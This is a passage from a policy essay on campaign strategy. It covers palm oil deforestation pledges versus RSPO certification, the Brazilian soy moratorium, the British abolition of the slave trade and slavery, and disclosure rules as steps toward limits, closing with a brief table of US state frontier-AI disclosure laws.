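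| | RSPO certification in 2013 | Wilmar's NDPE policy |
|---|---|---|
| Forest | No planting on primary forest or land of high conservation value | Also no clearing of other forest that stores a lot of carbon |
| Peat | Avoid large plantings | No new plantings |
| People | Community consent and labour standards | Respect for land and labour rights, and help for small farmers to sell to Wilmar |
| Who must comply | Certified plantations and mills | Wilmar, its subsidiaries and all its suppliers |
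| Checks | Outside auditors applying one public standard | Wilmar's own monitoring, with a promise to be transparent |

NDPE policies were much stricter than RSPO certification on forest, peat and suppliers, but RSPO had the better system of checks. Khor notes that each company's policy has its own clauses, which makes NDPE policies harder to compare than RSPO certificates.

Goon recalled in a 2019 interview, republished by the business association WBCSD, that Wilmar's rivals first asked whether it was mad. They followed within 18 months, though some first tried to commit to less than Wilmar had. Five large growers backed a Sustainable Palm Oil Manifesto that built on RSPO certification, and environmentalists criticised it as too weak. In September 2014, after heavy campaigning, the five suspended forest clearing for a year while they studied where to set their own carbon limit.

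### Whether certification helped or delayed the stronger demand

RSPO helped later campaigners by bringing Wilmar, Unilever and their competitors into the same negotiations and by making companies familiar with ideas such as high conservation value and community consent. Of the 24 growers and traders that PRI's group followed, 18 already had a policy on consent in 2017, and PRI attributes many of these policies to RSPO's rules. The investors first asked companies to join RSPO and later asked for commitments beyond membership.

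But certification did not build the traceability that NDPE requires, since a trader has to know which plantations its suppliers buy from. Wilmar began publishing its suppliers' names in 2015, two years after its pledge, and in 2017 only 7 of PRI's 24 companies had set a date for tracing all their oil to the plantation. The carbon limit also came from outside RSPO, through work that followed the Nestlé campaign.

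Greenpeace took a much harsher view of RSPO. When Wilmar signed, Greenpeace's forest campaigner Bustar Maitar said companies had spent years "hiding behind" such bodies. Some evidence supports him. Burger King had dropped Golden Agri under pressure in 2010, yet Grist reported in 2015 that Burger King and McDonald's still asked suppliers only for RSPO certification. RSPO revised its rules in April 2013, but campaigners dismissed the changes as inadequate. RSPO banned clearing high-carbon forest and all new planting on peat only in November 2018, almost five years after Wilmar did.

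The need for consensus caused much of this delay. If every member has to agree, the company that wants to do the least decides how far the others can go. Kuok spent several months trying to work through RSPO, and the resulting text was weaker than the one he eventually signed.

Even so, this history does not show that RSPO held back the stronger standard for nine years. In 2004 nobody had a tested method for deciding which forests to protect for their carbon, and the big brands did not start dropping suppliers until 2010. Without RSPO, campaigners might have won NDPE a little sooner, or they might have spent those years getting companies to discuss the subject at all. The stronger standard came mostly from outside RSPO, which adopted it only after the largest traders did. Campaigners who help found a similar body should therefore avoid a rule that lets its most reluctant members veto improvements.

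### What happened to the forests

The evidence that certification protected forests is weak. EIA cites a 2018 study in which certified plantations did no better than uncertified ones at protecting orangutans, reducing fires or relieving poverty. It also cites a finding that 75 per cent of certified plantations stood on land that in the past 30 years had lost forest or held endangered animals. That figure mostly describes where plantations are, and much of the damage may have come before certification.

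RSPO (2026) defends its record with fire data. Between January and September 2026, 14,500 hectares burned in certified concessions, or 0.8 per cent of the 1.9 million hectares that burned across Indonesia. That share would be impressive only if certified concessions made up much more than 0.8 per cent of the land at risk of fire. A comparison with similar uncertified plantations would be more informative.

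Trase's *Indonesia* (2026) measures the share of Indonesian palm oil exports handled by companies with an NDPE or other zero-deforestation commitment. That share was nearly 93 per cent in 2024, according to UA.News' *Indonesia’s domestic palm oil consumption linked to two-thirds of deforestation risk*. The figure includes companies that have made a commitment but don't keep it.

Deforestation has also fallen sharply. From 2018 to 2022, companies cleared an average of 32,406 hectares of Indonesian forest a year for industrial palm oil, according to UkrAgroConsult's *Indonesia’s Palm Oil Dilemma*. That was 18 per cent of the peak a decade earlier, which implies a peak of about 180,000 hectares. Output rose while clearing fell. Trase put the 2024 figure at about 32,000 hectares, and Mongabay's *Loopholes undermine palm oil industrys antideforestation pledges* (2026) reports more than 31,000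 for 2025. But in the Papua region, clearing doubled in 2025 to 7,300 hectares.

Palm-driven deforestation has slowed since 2015, soon after the main traders signed NDPE policies, so the timing is consistent with the policies having worked. But Mighty Earth's *How Pressuring Corporations Can Save the Amazon from Destruction* credits better government monitoring as well as pressure on companies. Mighty Earth, which Hurowitz now leads, has an incentive to attribute the whole decline to campaigns, so its admission that monitoring also helped is significant.

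Campaigners also had to return to make companies carry out their commitments. In September 2018 Greenpeace activists occupied a Wilmar refinery. Eco-Business reports that the following week Wilmar announced a plan to monitor its suppliers by satellite and make its whole supply chain comply with NDPE by 2020. Greenpeace objected that suppliers still did not have to hand over maps of their land. In December Wilmar said it would also suspend purchases from suppliers that broke the policy. Goon said a year later that the December commitment had brought Wilmar no new customers and that none of its peers had matched it. He also asked why campaigners targeted the companies that were actually trying, which is the complaint we would expect from the hold-up problem.

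### Buyers who never promised anything

A grower that Wilmar rejects can sell to someone else. Goon estimated in 2019 that buyers who ask no questions took 10 million tonnes of palm oil a year. According to SEI, an environmental research institute, the four largest exporters' share of Indonesia's exports fell from 68 per cent in 2015 to 59 per cent in 2020 as smaller traders grew. Many of those traders had weak commitments or published little about their suppliers. Global Canopy's *Deforestation for palm oil exports falls in Indonesia* finds that oil from fast-growing traders with a pledge but no traceability report carried 1.7 times the deforestation risk of other exports.

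The largest of these markets is now Indonesia itself, which used more than half of its own palm oil in 2024. Trase links that use to 629,000 hectares of deforestation, two-thirds of the total for the country's palm oil. The figure covers ten years of clearing, which Trase assigns to buyers according to how much they bought from each region, so it does not mean that Indonesian consumers caused that much clearing in 2024. But it suggests that a tonne sold in Indonesia carries almost twice the deforestation risk of a tonne exported.

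Indonesia's own demand for palm oil is also likely to grow. Since July 2026 the country has required diesel fuel to contain 50 per cent biodiesel, and Hanung (2026) reports in *Biodiesel push risks reviving palm oil deforestation* that the government is considering turning millions of hectares of "degraded forests" into plantations. Campaigners can threaten Nestlé's reputation with its customers, but they have no similar leverage over a government that wants to produce its own fuel.

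### Europe turns the promise into law

The EU adopted its Deforestation Regulation in 2023. Companies that sell palm oil, soy, beef, coffee and several other products in the EU will have to show that the goods did not come from land deforested after 2020 and that producers obeyed local law. They must also file a statement before the goods go on sale. EIA says a company cannot satisfy the regulation with an RSPO certificate alone. RSPO's review found that its rules did not fully match the regulation's requirements on deforestation, legality or traceability.

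The law was due to apply from the end of 2024, but the EU delayed it by two years after opposition from Brazil, Indonesia and the United States (Abnett, 2026, *EU adds some palm oil products to deforestation law, removes leather*). According to the law firm Matheson's *EU Deforestation Regulation* (2026), the law will apply to larger companies from 30 December 2026 and to the smallest from 30 June 2027. Some palm oil derivatives have until December 2027. Ireland's draft penalties include fines of up to €10 million or 4 per cent of a company's EU turnover.

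About 89 per cent of the Indonesian palm oil sold to the EU in 2024 already came under a corporate commitment, so the law mainly adds penalties and a requirement for proof to commitments that most sellers have already made. Compliance should cost less for companies that built good tracing systems for NDPE. But the law does not cover palm oil that Indonesia burns as fuel, and exporters could send compliant oil to Europe and the rest elsewhere.

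### The soy traders who started with the costly promise

Brazil's soy traders accepted a costly constraint without first making a cheaper pledge. In 2006, facing boycott threats and pressure from foreign buyers, they agreed to the Amazon Soy Moratorium, under which they would stop buying soy from newly cleared land in the Amazon. The moratorium later applied to all land cleared after July 2008. It was stricter than Brazilian law, which lets farmers in the Amazon clear 20 per cent of their land.

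The moratorium worked well for a voluntary agreement. AP's *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* (2026) cites a July 2026 study in *Science* which found that the moratorium cut deforestation in at-risk areas by 35 per cent in its first decade without hurting productivity. Direct clearing for soy fell almost to zero. Between 2009 and 2022, deforestation in the monitored municipalities fell by 69 per cent while the area planted with soy grew by 344 per cent, according to TNOnline's *STF valida leis que punem signatárias da moratória da soja*. The 35 per cent figure is the better measure of the moratorium's effect, because the 69 per cent fall also reflects government enforcement and other changes in those years.

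Farmers resented losing buyers for soy they had grown legally, and they took their complaint to regulators and state politicians. According to *Soy Moratorium* (2026), a summary by the law firm Lefosse Advogados, the investigative arm of Brazil's competition authority opened a case against about 30 companies in August 2025 and ordered them to suspend the moratorium. A federal court blocked the order within days, and in November a Supreme Court judge froze all the related cases.

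State tax laws did more damage to the moratorium. Mato Grosso, the country's largest soy-producing state, had passed a law denying tax benefits to companies in the moratorium, which took effect at the start of 2026. ADM, Cargill, Cofco and other major traders left that January. In August the Supreme Court ruled that the moratorium was legal but that states could withhold tax benefits from companies that joined it. The competition authority permanently closed its case in October. The head of the traders' association thinks its members are unlikely to return, according to Ámbito's *Alerta ambiental*.

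The moratorium had lasted almost 20 years, so skipping the cheap first step did not make it fragile from the start. It is also unclear whether an earlier certification scheme would have saved it, because the state laws penalise companies for any environmental agreement stricter than Brazilian law. Farmers bore much of the cost of the traders' promise but had never agreed to it. Once they had persuaded a state government to make the promise expensive for the traders too, the traders gave it up within weeks. The *Science* study estimates that the moratorium's end could lead to 1.4 million hectares of additional deforestation over the next decade.

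## Ending the British slave trade before slavery

Like the campaigners who confronted Brazil's soy traders, those who set out to end British slavery opened with a costly demand. According to Historic England's *The Slave Trade and Abolition*, twelve men formed a committee at a London bookshop and printer's in May 1787. They asked Parliament to abolish the slave trade, in which British ships carried captives from Africa to the Americas, but not to free the people already enslaved in Britain's Caribbean colonies. Parliament ended the trade in 1807, but slavery continued in those colonies until the 1830s.

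### Why the committee chose the trade

Granville Sharp, a clerk who had spent two decades helping black people fight their owners in English courts, wanted the committee to attack slavery itself. According to Harmer, the other founders rejected his proposal but elected him chairman.

*Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement* (Anthis and Anthis, 2017), a Sentience Institute study, explains why they turned him down. To free the enslaved, Parliament would have had to overrule the colonies' own legislatures and take away property, which British law protected strongly. Parliament could stop British ships from carrying captives without doing either.

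The committee also had a theory of how the smaller demand would lead to the larger one. On Caribbean plantations more people died than were born, so planters relied on buying new captives. James Ramsay, a minister who had lived in the West Indies, argued that planters treated people brutally because they could easily import more. Once the trade stopped, they would have to take better care of the people they had. Thomas Clarkson, who travelled the country collecting evidence for the committee, later wrote that its members expected to lay the axe "to the root of the whole evil" by ending the trade.

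If planters changed nothing, the enslaved population would shrink. If they improved conditions enough, enslaved people would come to resemble free labourers, and emancipation would be an easy next step. But better treatment could also make slavery permanent, because planters would not need imports if the enslaved population replaced itself. In the American South, births already exceeded deaths, so planters there had little to fear when the United States banned the trade at the same time as Britain. Slavery in the South lasted until the 1860s.

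Accounts differ on how many abolitionists had this second step in mind. Anthis and Anthis say that nearly all the London campaigners ultimately wanted emancipation. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, says the vast majority did not talk about ending the trade as a first step towards emancipation, and expected a gradual cycle of improvement instead. Both could be right, since campaigners had reason to keep quiet about a hope that would alarm Parliament. William Wilberforce, who led the cause in Parliament, left that hope out of his first major speech against the trade in 1789.

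### A first demand that was already expensive

In peak years British ships carried as many captives as those of all other nations combined. Profits from the trade and the plantations together may have come to 5 per cent of national income. The planters and merchants were widely regarded as the strongest lobby of the time, and they taxed their own imports to fund their lobbying. They also had friends in the royal family. *Royal Attitudes to the Atlantic Slave Trade and Abolition* (2023) describes a silver-gilt dinner service that Jamaica's Assembly gave the Duke of Clarence, a son of George III, to thank him for defending the trade and slavery.

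The British antislavery campaign is therefore much better evidence about asking for part of a goal before the whole than about starting with a cheap commitment.

In 1788, while the campaign pursued its main demand, Parliament adopted less demanding measures, limiting how many captives a ship could carry and requiring every ship to have a doctor. The committee worried that regulating the trade would undermine the claim that it was fundamentally unjust. Ship owners often evaded the rules, and public anger kept growing. In 1792 Parliament received 519 petitions for abolishing or reforming the trade, with 390,000 signatures, over six times as many as in 1788.

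Defenders of the trade also proposed improvements. In 1797 an MP who opposed abolition persuaded the Commons to ask the colonies to improve the "manners and morality" of the enslaved and encourage them to have more children, so that planters would need fewer captives. The motion passed by 99 votes to 63, while abolition failed that year by 74 to 82. Some of the MPs who voted for the milder measure were probably glad to have an alternative to abolition.

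### Twenty years to end the trade

The Commons came close to abolishing the slave trade in April 1792. *The Debate on a Motion for the Abolition of the Slave-Trade* records that Henry Dundas, a powerful Scottish minister, presented a petition for abolition from the people of Edinburgh. He then argued for gradual abolition. The Commons rejected an immediate end to the trade but voted by 151 to 132 to stop it from 1796. The Lords, the unelected upper house, held their own hearings until the session ran out, and the measure lapsed.

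The Lords had no interest in abolition on any timetable, so an immediate ban would almost certainly have failed there too. The word "gradual" is therefore unlikely to explain why the trade lasted another 15 years. Britain then went to war with revolutionary France. The government restricted public meetings to 50 people, abolitionist committees stopped meeting, and bill after bill failed in the Commons.

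In 1806 the lawyer James Stephen proposed a narrower measure, a ban on supplying captives to France and its allies. The abolitionists let the Attorney General introduce it as a wartime measure and barely mentioned the evils of slavery, and Wilberforce did not speak. The Foreign Slave Trade Act passed easily, with few MPs present. Estimates of how much of the British trade it cut off range from a quarter to three-quarters.

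In 1807 Parliament abolished the rest of the slave trade. This looks like a successful escalation, since the 1806 law left merchants with less trade to defend and encouraged the campaigners. But the new prime minister, Lord Grenville, was also more committed to abolition than his predecessor and had more influence in the Lords. Some candidates had switched sides in the 1806 election because voters cared about the issue, and the price of sugar had collapsed.

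That collapse is central to a long dispute among historians. Animal Charity Evaluators summarises the dispute in an archived study that it no longer considers up to its current standards. Eric Williams argued that Britain gave up the trade, and later slavery, mainly because Caribbean plantations were in long-term economic decline. Seymour Drescher replied in 1977 that slavery was still valuable and that mass campaigning had ended the trade. David Beck Ryden has since revived part of Williams's case by pointing to a crisis of overproduction. By 1799 creditors had forced the sale of 100 of Jamaica's 830 estates and begun proceedings against another 115.

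Animal Charity Evaluators mostly agrees with Drescher but accepts that the slump may explain why the Lords finally agreed to abolition. This seems the best reading. Petitioning peaked in 1792, when sugar was profitable and the Lords would not act. By 1807 public campaigning had been weak for a decade, so the movement's strength alone does not explain the timing. The slump also leaves unexplained why anyone wanted to abolish the trade rather than subsidise the planters, since Parliament did both.

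Enslaved people had helped cause the slump. In 1791 they rose against their owners in St Domingue, the French colony that produced a third of the world's sugar, and in 1804 they founded the independent state of Haiti. Planters in British and rival colonies borrowed heavily to replace the lost sugar, and eventually produced too much. Animal Charity Evaluators reports a consensus that the threat of uprisings did little to persuade Parliament in 1807, since opponents of abolition raised it more often than supporters did. But the revolution had weakened British planters' finances and removed the fear that France would take over Britain's share of the slave trade.

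### What happened on the plantations

The theory of 1787 mostly failed. Anthis and Anthis cite one historian's figures showing that the enslaved population of the British Caribbean fell from 775,000 to 665,000, or about 14 per cent, in the 26 years between the end of the trade and 1833. At that rate, the population would have taken nearly 120 years to halve, so slavery left to die out would have lasted into the twentieth century.

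The decline also suggests that planters did not improve conditions enough for births to match deaths, though population totals are a crude measure of treatment because they also fall when owners free people. In the 1820s planters were doing somewhat more to protect health and safety in order to raise the birth rate. When emancipation approached, many withdrew privileges they had granted since 1807. Planters had made these improvements to keep slavery going, and making them brought them no closer to accepting free labour.

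The theory also delayed the movement. The committee dissolved after its victory, and leading abolitionists said nothing in public about emancipation. Stephen may have been the only one among them who doubted that slavery would die out on its own. Campaigners did not found a society to end slavery until sixteen years later. They waited because they believed that ending the trade would end slavery without another campaign, not because they had been bought off or the public had lost interest.

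Parliament could have limited slavery itself in 1807, when a younger MP proposed that children born to enslaved mothers from then on should be free. Pennsylvania had passed a similar law in 1780, but it required the children to serve until they were 28. Wilberforce opposed the proposal because he did not want to seem radical. If Parliament had adopted and enforced it, nobody under 26 would have been enslaved by 1833. It would have worked like a ban on installing new cages on farms, except that slave owners would have objected at once. Wilberforce may have been right that it would endanger the bill to abolish the slave trade.

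### From registration to immediate emancipation

The next steps began as ways to enforce the ban on the slave trade. Abolitionists feared that planters were smuggling in captives, so they proposed an official register of everyone enslaved in the colonies. In 1819, Parliament passed a law to create one.

By 1823 slavery was plainly not fading away. Some of the old committee joined younger campaigners to found a society for the "Mitigation and Gradual Abolition" of slavery. Its leader in Parliament, Thomas Fowell Buxton, again asked for freedom for children born to enslaved mothers. The Commons refused but approved a policy of *amelioration*, meaning laws to make slavery less cruel. These gave enslaved people the right to marry and own property, Sundays off, and some protection from whipping. Parliament set no date for ending slavery and left the colonies to enforce the changes.

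The colonial legislatures largely ignored them. In Trinidad, which the British government ruled more directly, officials imposed 43 rules in 1824, including one that let enslaved people buy their freedom at an assessed price. Two years later assessors valued one woman at three times what her owner had paid, far more than she could ever earn. In Mauritius, where enslaved people could take complaints of abuse to court, many were punished for bringing "false" ones.

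Elizabeth Heyrick, a former schoolteacher, thought campaigners should stop asking for gradual measures. Her 1824 pamphlet *Immediate, not Gradual Abolition* attacked the national antislavery society's caution and defended the right of the enslaved to rebel. She also campaigned for a new boycott of Caribbean sugar. About 70 women's antislavery societies formed, and in 1826 the one in Sheffield became the first antislavery society to demand immediate emancipation. In 1830 the Birmingham women withheld their annual donation to the national society until it gave up gradualism. That July the national society announced that it would ask Parliament for immediate emancipation.

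The Birmingham women threatened their own side financially, much as a campaign threatens a company. It is unclear how much their threat mattered, because the colonies' refusal to carry out the reforms had already discredited gradualism. Heyrick's pamphlet did not bring a quick victory. By the end of the 1820s the movement was losing momentum, and she was exhausted and depressed. The movement revived in 1830 alongside a much larger public campaign to reform Parliament.

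### Rebellion, reform and the Act of 1833

Just after Christmas 1831, Samuel Sharpe, an enslaved Baptist preacher in Jamaica, led what became the largest rising in the history of Britain's colonies. He seems to have planned a strike for half the wages of free workers. The rebels burned more than 200 plantations before troops defeated them about a month later.

After the rising, the naval commander in the West Indies and a senior official at the Colonial Office both warned that more revolts would follow unless Parliament freed the enslaved. If rebellion became widespread, the official said, Britain might not be able to suppress it and could lose its colonies as France had lost St Domingue. Jamaican planters hurt their own cause by attacking white missionaries, whom they blamed for the revolt. The missionaries toured Britain and described people flogged for praying. British Baptists and Methodists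 seem to have identified with them more readily than with the rebels.

Then the Reform Act of 1832 gave more men the vote, though still fewer than one in five in England and Wales had it. The next election was expected to halve the number of MPs with interests in the West Indies. Campaigners asked every candidate to pledge support for emancipation, and about 200 did. The historian Robert Fogel thinks Parliament would have freed the enslaved even without electoral reform. He thinks aristocrats supported emancipation to placate a restless public and protect interests they cared about more.

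By the time Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833, the planters' lobby had nearly given up on keeping slavery and was fighting for compensation. The owners received a sum equal to roughly 40 per cent of the national budget, while the people they had enslaved received nothing. Under the cost rule, this compensation counts as a large reward for conceding.

The Act also gave owners several more years of unpaid labour. It called most of the people it freed "apprentices" and made them work 45 hours a week without wages, for four years if they were domestic servants and six if they worked in the fields. Apprentices went on strike, half a million British women signed a petition, and Parliament cut the longer term to four years. Apprenticeship ended on 1 August 1838.

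### What the first victory contributed

The 1807 ban on the slave trade gave campaigners a law to enforce, and when fines proved too weak, Parliament made slave trading a serious crime in 1811. The navy patrolled the Atlantic and may have cut the international trade from the coasts it watched by 75 per cent. British planters supported these patrols because they wanted foreign competitors to lose their supply of captives too, much as Citigroup wanted rival banks to match its concession. But this interest in suppressing the trade gave planters no reason to accept emancipation.

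The win also showed that a moral campaign could defeat the planters in Parliament. In 1814, when a peace treaty would have let France resume its slave trade, abolitionists gathered more than 750,000 signatures in just over a month, which suggests that success had not made the public complacent. Still, campaigners had developed mass petitioning, local committees and the sugar boycott by 1792, long before they won anything substantial. Jones (1998), in *Popular abolitionism in national and regional politics, 1787-1838*, credits the London societies' networks of provincial correspondents with organising public pressure throughout the period. The movement might have kept most of those skills even if it had spent the same years campaigning unsuccessfully against slavery.

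Resistance by enslaved people matters more to the abolition of slavery in 1833 than to the abolition of the slave trade in 1807. Brown told 80,000 Hours that slave rebellions were themselves a form of antislavery, and that he knew of no slaveholding society that simply decided it had had enough. He thinks abolition was unlikely and that powerful people had to see some benefit in it. By 1832 the prospect of losing whole colonies had given British officials a reason to end slavery.

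The effects of the campaign are hard to separate from those of the resistance. Before several risings, rumours spread among the enslaved that Britain had already freed them and that local owners were hiding the news. The rebels in Demerara in 1823 knew something of the debates in Parliament. The colony killed about 250 of them and condemned a missionary, who died in prison, and these deaths caused outrage in Britain. Each partial reform may therefore have encouraged the enslaved to rebel for full freedom, which the 1787 committee had not planned.

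It is impossible to know whether Sharp's demand would have brought freedom sooner. Ending the trade alone took 20 years, and the objections about property and colonial self-government would have been stronger against emancipation. Demanding both at once might also have delayed the end of the trade. British ships had carried more than three million captives in a little over a century and a half, or about 20,000 a year, so ending the trade was worthwhile even though it did not lead to emancipation as planned. The stronger criticism is that the committee's successors waited so long after 1807 before asking for more.

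### When small reforms helped

Anthis and Anthis conclude that small reforms are likely to create more momentum than complacency, at least if campaigners present them as steps towards ending the whole institution and don't exaggerate how much they help the victims, and if the industry fails to carry them out fully.

The reforms of 1823 fit this description well. The society stated its final goal in its name, and moderate politicians turned against the planters for defying the reforms. In 1833 the colonial secretary, Edward Stanley, recalled that the Commons had confidently expected the colonies to act. He complained that every colonial legislature had "disregarded" the reforms. Anthis and Anthis therefore advise campaigners to win one major restriction first, then ask for smaller reforms that go further than the industry will accept, and publicise the industry's failure to comply.

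The years before 1807 fit less well, because campaigners then rarely mentioned emancipation. Anthis and Anthis also say that nobody seems to have cited the 1788 rules as proof that the trade was humane enough. But their own account of the 1806 debate includes a lord who made that kind of argument, without success. He opposed a ban because he feared that smugglers would treat captives more cruelly than the existing "well-regulated" trade did.

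It is also risky to rely on an industry breaking its promises. While Parliament waited for the colonies to comply, enslaved people kept suffering the abuses that the reforms were supposed to stop. The colonies' defiance helped the campaign because Parliament could overrule them and an organised movement was demanding that it do so. Campaigners who have only an agreement with a company may have nobody to enforce it when the company stops complying.

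We cannot tell from one case which of the three conditions mattered, because clear framing, failed reforms, rebellion, a wider electorate and a weakened sugar economy all occurred within about ten years. The case shows that a partial victory need not prevent a complete one, even when campaigners are wrong about how the first will lead to the second. It cannot show how often that happens, and it is even weaker evidence about companies, which can withdraw a pledge without needing a law repealed.

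## When disclosure rules lead to limits and when they do not

A *disclosure rule* makes companies report something, such as their pollution, without making them change it. Campaigners often ask for one in the hope that a limit will follow. The register of enslaved people that Parliament ordered in 1819 was similar. It did not free anyone, but it gave abolitionists figures, which Thomas Fowell Buxton later used to argue that the enslaved population was shrinking.

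### Why reporting might come first

Companies resist disclosure less than limits because disclosure costs them little beyond staff and record-keeping. Once each company reports how much it pollutes, officials have the data they need to set a limit that most can meet. The figures also show which companies lag, and the others may welcome a limit that mainly hurts those rivals. Reporting creates jobs measuring pollution too, and the people who hold those jobs want the rules to last.

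Researchers on climate policy call this kind of progression *policy sequencing*. Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues (2017), in *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way*, set out the theory in a working paper, and published an article on it as *Sequencing to Ratchet Up Climate Policy Stringency* (2018). They argue that an early policy can remove a barrier to a stricter one, and they describe four kinds of barrier:

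- **Cost:** the technology is too expensive, or the policy wastes money.
- **Opposition:** established companies profit from current practice, and no organised group profits from changing it.
- **Weak institutions:** officials lack expertise or public trust, or someone can veto the policy.
- **Free riding:** other places do nothing, so business and pollution move there.

In their model, the tightest barrier determines how strict a policy can be. Suppose cost alone would limit a government to cutting pollution by 30 per cent, industry's opposition to 20 per cent, and officials' ignorance of who pollutes to 10 per cent. The government can then cut pollution by only 10 per cent. If a disclosure rule removes the ignorance, the government can cut it by 20 per cent, but better data won't allow deeper cuts until the opposition weakens. Disclosure should therefore lead to a limit mainly where ignorance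 was the chief obstacle.

Pahle and colleagues draw their examples from California and Germany. California's air-quality regulator spent decades building up an expert staff before it turned to climate policy. Germany's subsidies made solar power much cheaper and created companies that supported its expansion. The country raised its target for renewable electricity from 20 per cent by 2020 to at least 80 per cent by 2050.

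But those companies may also have become an obstacle. Pahle and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that the companies oppose replacing their subsidies with a higher carbon price, and call this kind of outcome a "bad lock-in". *Policy Sequencing toward Decarbonization* (Meckling, Sterner and Wagner, 2017) also warns of lock-in and of companies capturing too much of the money. Disclosure could have a similar effect if the consultants who write companies' reports prefer more reporting to a limit.

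*Policy sequencing towards carbon pricing among the world's largest emitters* (Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff, 2022) found sequences of this kind consistently across the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters. But governments may try the easy policies first whether or not those help with the hard ones. Pahle and colleagues say that to show one policy led to another, a researcher has to identify the barrier to the stricter policy, explain how the earlier policy lowered it, and show that the stricter policy followed as a result. They admit this is very hard to do rigorously.

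### New York's buildings

In 2009 New York City passed a law requiring the owners of large buildings to report their energy use every year. The city later published the figures, and a 2018 law made owners display a letter grade for efficiency. None of these measures required owners to use less energy. In 2019 the city adopted Local Law 97, which caps greenhouse gas emissions from most buildings over 25,000 square feet.

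The cap depends mainly on a building's size and use. According to The Real Deal (2026), a property magazine, the city wants these buildings to cut emissions by 40 per cent by 2030 and become carbon neutral by 2050. Each year, an owner who exceeds the cap owes $268 for every ton above it.

The first caps applied to emissions in 2024. The New York City Department of Buildings' *New Compliance Data Shows Impact of Local Law 97* (2026) reports that owners of about 91 per cent of the private buildings under the law filed the required reports. Of the roughly 28,000 buildings whose owners filed, 93 per cent met their cap, so about 85 per cent of all the buildings both filed and complied. Urban Green Council's *Progress on 2024 limits under LL97*, which uses the yearly energy reports, puts compliance at 91 per cent of all buildings, so some owners who did not file probably met the cap anyway.

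These rates are high partly because the first caps were lenient. The city had expected only 20 per cent of buildings to miss them, and The Real Deal's *New York City Building Emissions Compliance Outpacing Projections* (2023) reported a review that found 11 per cent off track. The 2030 caps will be harder to meet.

Enforcement has also been gentle. The city relaxed its filing deadlines in 2025 (Zhang, 2025, *NYC building owners cooperate on emissions caps, but challenges will mount*). The buildings commissioner said his priority was "compliance over penalties", according to Hoodline (2026), though owners who kept failing to file would receive summonses. As of May 2026, the property site CityRealty knew of no fines, which it attributed to a backlog of filings. A group of apartment owners sued in 2022 to overturn the law but failed.

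New York comes close to passing the test that Pahle and colleagues set. Without a decade of energy reports, the city could hardly have written caps for each building type that about four-fifths of owners could already meet. But the reports do not explain why the city acted in 2019 rather than five years earlier. Public concern about the climate had grown in the meantime, and might have led to some kind of cap even without the reports.

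### Trans fat

American food companies once made many biscuits, margarines and fried foods with partially hydrogenated oils, which contain trans fat and raise the risk of heart disease. In 2003 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) ordered companies to list trans fat on nutrition labels from January 2006. In 2015 it ruled that the oils were no longer "generally recognized as safe" and gave companies until June 2018 to stop adding them to most foods.

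Much of the change came between the two rules. The FDA estimated that average trans-fat intake fell from 4.6 grams a day in 2003 to 1 gram in 2012. Government researchers also found that blood levels of trans fat among white American adults fell by 58 per cent between 2000 and 2009.

Companies changed their recipes because they did not want shoppers to see how much trans fat was in their food, and because they could find other oils. Besides informing officials, the label led companies to develop substitutes, so by 2015 the FDA was asking them to remove only about a fifth of the trans fat that people had been eating in 2003. There was still a reason to set a limit, because a company could print "0 g" on any food with less than half a gram per serving, and people often eat several servings.

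Labelling was one of several causes. New York City voted in 2006 to restrict trans fat in restaurants, where the labelling rule did not apply, and lawsuits and press coverage had already made trans fat notorious.

### Toxic releases

The Toxics Release Inventory falls between success and failure. Congress created it after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands in 1984. It required American factories to report how much of certain toxic chemicals they released each year. Some companies reacted before the public had seen the figures. In 1988 the chemical company Monsanto promised to cut its toxic air emissions by 90 per cent. Over roughly the first decade, reported releases of the chemicals first listed fell by nearly half.

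Researchers disagree about how much of that fall was real. Factories may estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a new method can lower the reported total even if releases stay the same. Factories also don't have to report a chemical if they use less than a set amount of it. In 2008, the economist Lori Bennear calculated that this threshold could account for up to 40 per cent of the reported decline in Massachusetts. In 2006, Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton compared factories' reports with readings from government air monitors and found that large reported drops in some chemicals did not match the readings.

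Some of the fall was probably real, but other environmental laws also contributed to it. Trans fat is a stronger case for disclosure because blood tests confirmed what the companies' labels suggested.

Congress never set a general limit on the releases that factories report, but disclosure helped bring about limits on some of them. The inventory's first national totals showed more than two billion pounds of toxic air emissions a year, which strengthened the case for the Clean Air Act amendments of 1990. The amendments required the Environmental Protection Agency to set standards for 189 hazardous air pollutants.

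### Conflict minerals

In 2010 Congress tried using disclosure to address a more distant harm, the funding of armed groups in the eastern Democratic Republic of Congo, which earn money by selling or taxing tin, tungsten, tantalum and gold. The law required companies listed in the United States to find out whether any of these minerals in their products came from Congo or its neighbours. A company with reason to think they did may then have to investigate its suppliers.

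Many of those investigations fail. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, estimated that 67 per cent of companies that investigated in 2015 could not confirm where their minerals came from, and about 97 per cent could not tell whether the minerals had benefited armed groups (GAO 2016). The share unable to determine the source had fallen only to 62 per cent by 2023, according to GAO's *Conflict Minerals*. The number of companies filing fell from 1,321 in 2014 to 1,005 in 2022, according to *Some US companies not filing conflict-mineral reports, GAO says*.

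GAO found that the rule had not improved peace and security in Congo, though experts told it that the rule had raised awareness of the problem.

Congress has not followed the disclosure rule with a limit, and it would have struggled to write one. To ban minerals that fund armed groups, officials would need to identify them, and smuggling makes gold especially hard to trace. A ban on all minerals from eastern Congo would be simpler, but it would hurt miners who pay no armed group. The mines are also outside American regulators' jurisdiction, and few American shoppers know what tantalum is.

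The rule also gave companies little reason to find out more. A company that discovers it has been funding an armed group faces no penalty if it reports this, and one that cannot trace its minerals can report that instead. In 2014 a federal appeals court struck down a requirement that companies describe some products as not found to be "conflict free". In 2026 companies still had relief from enforcement of some rules on investigating suppliers, according to Skadden's *Conflict Minerals Disclosures Due June 1, 2026* (2026). Under Europe's deforestation law, by contrast, a company that cannot show where its palm oil came from may not sell it in the EU.

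### State laws on frontier AI

American states have begun with disclosure for AI too. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required annual audits and barred developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, and a year later signed a bill that focused on disclosure.

| Law | Signed | Main requirements | Status in early December 2026 |
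|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | September 2025 | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents, protect whistleblowers | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | Similar duties | Takes effect in January 2027 |
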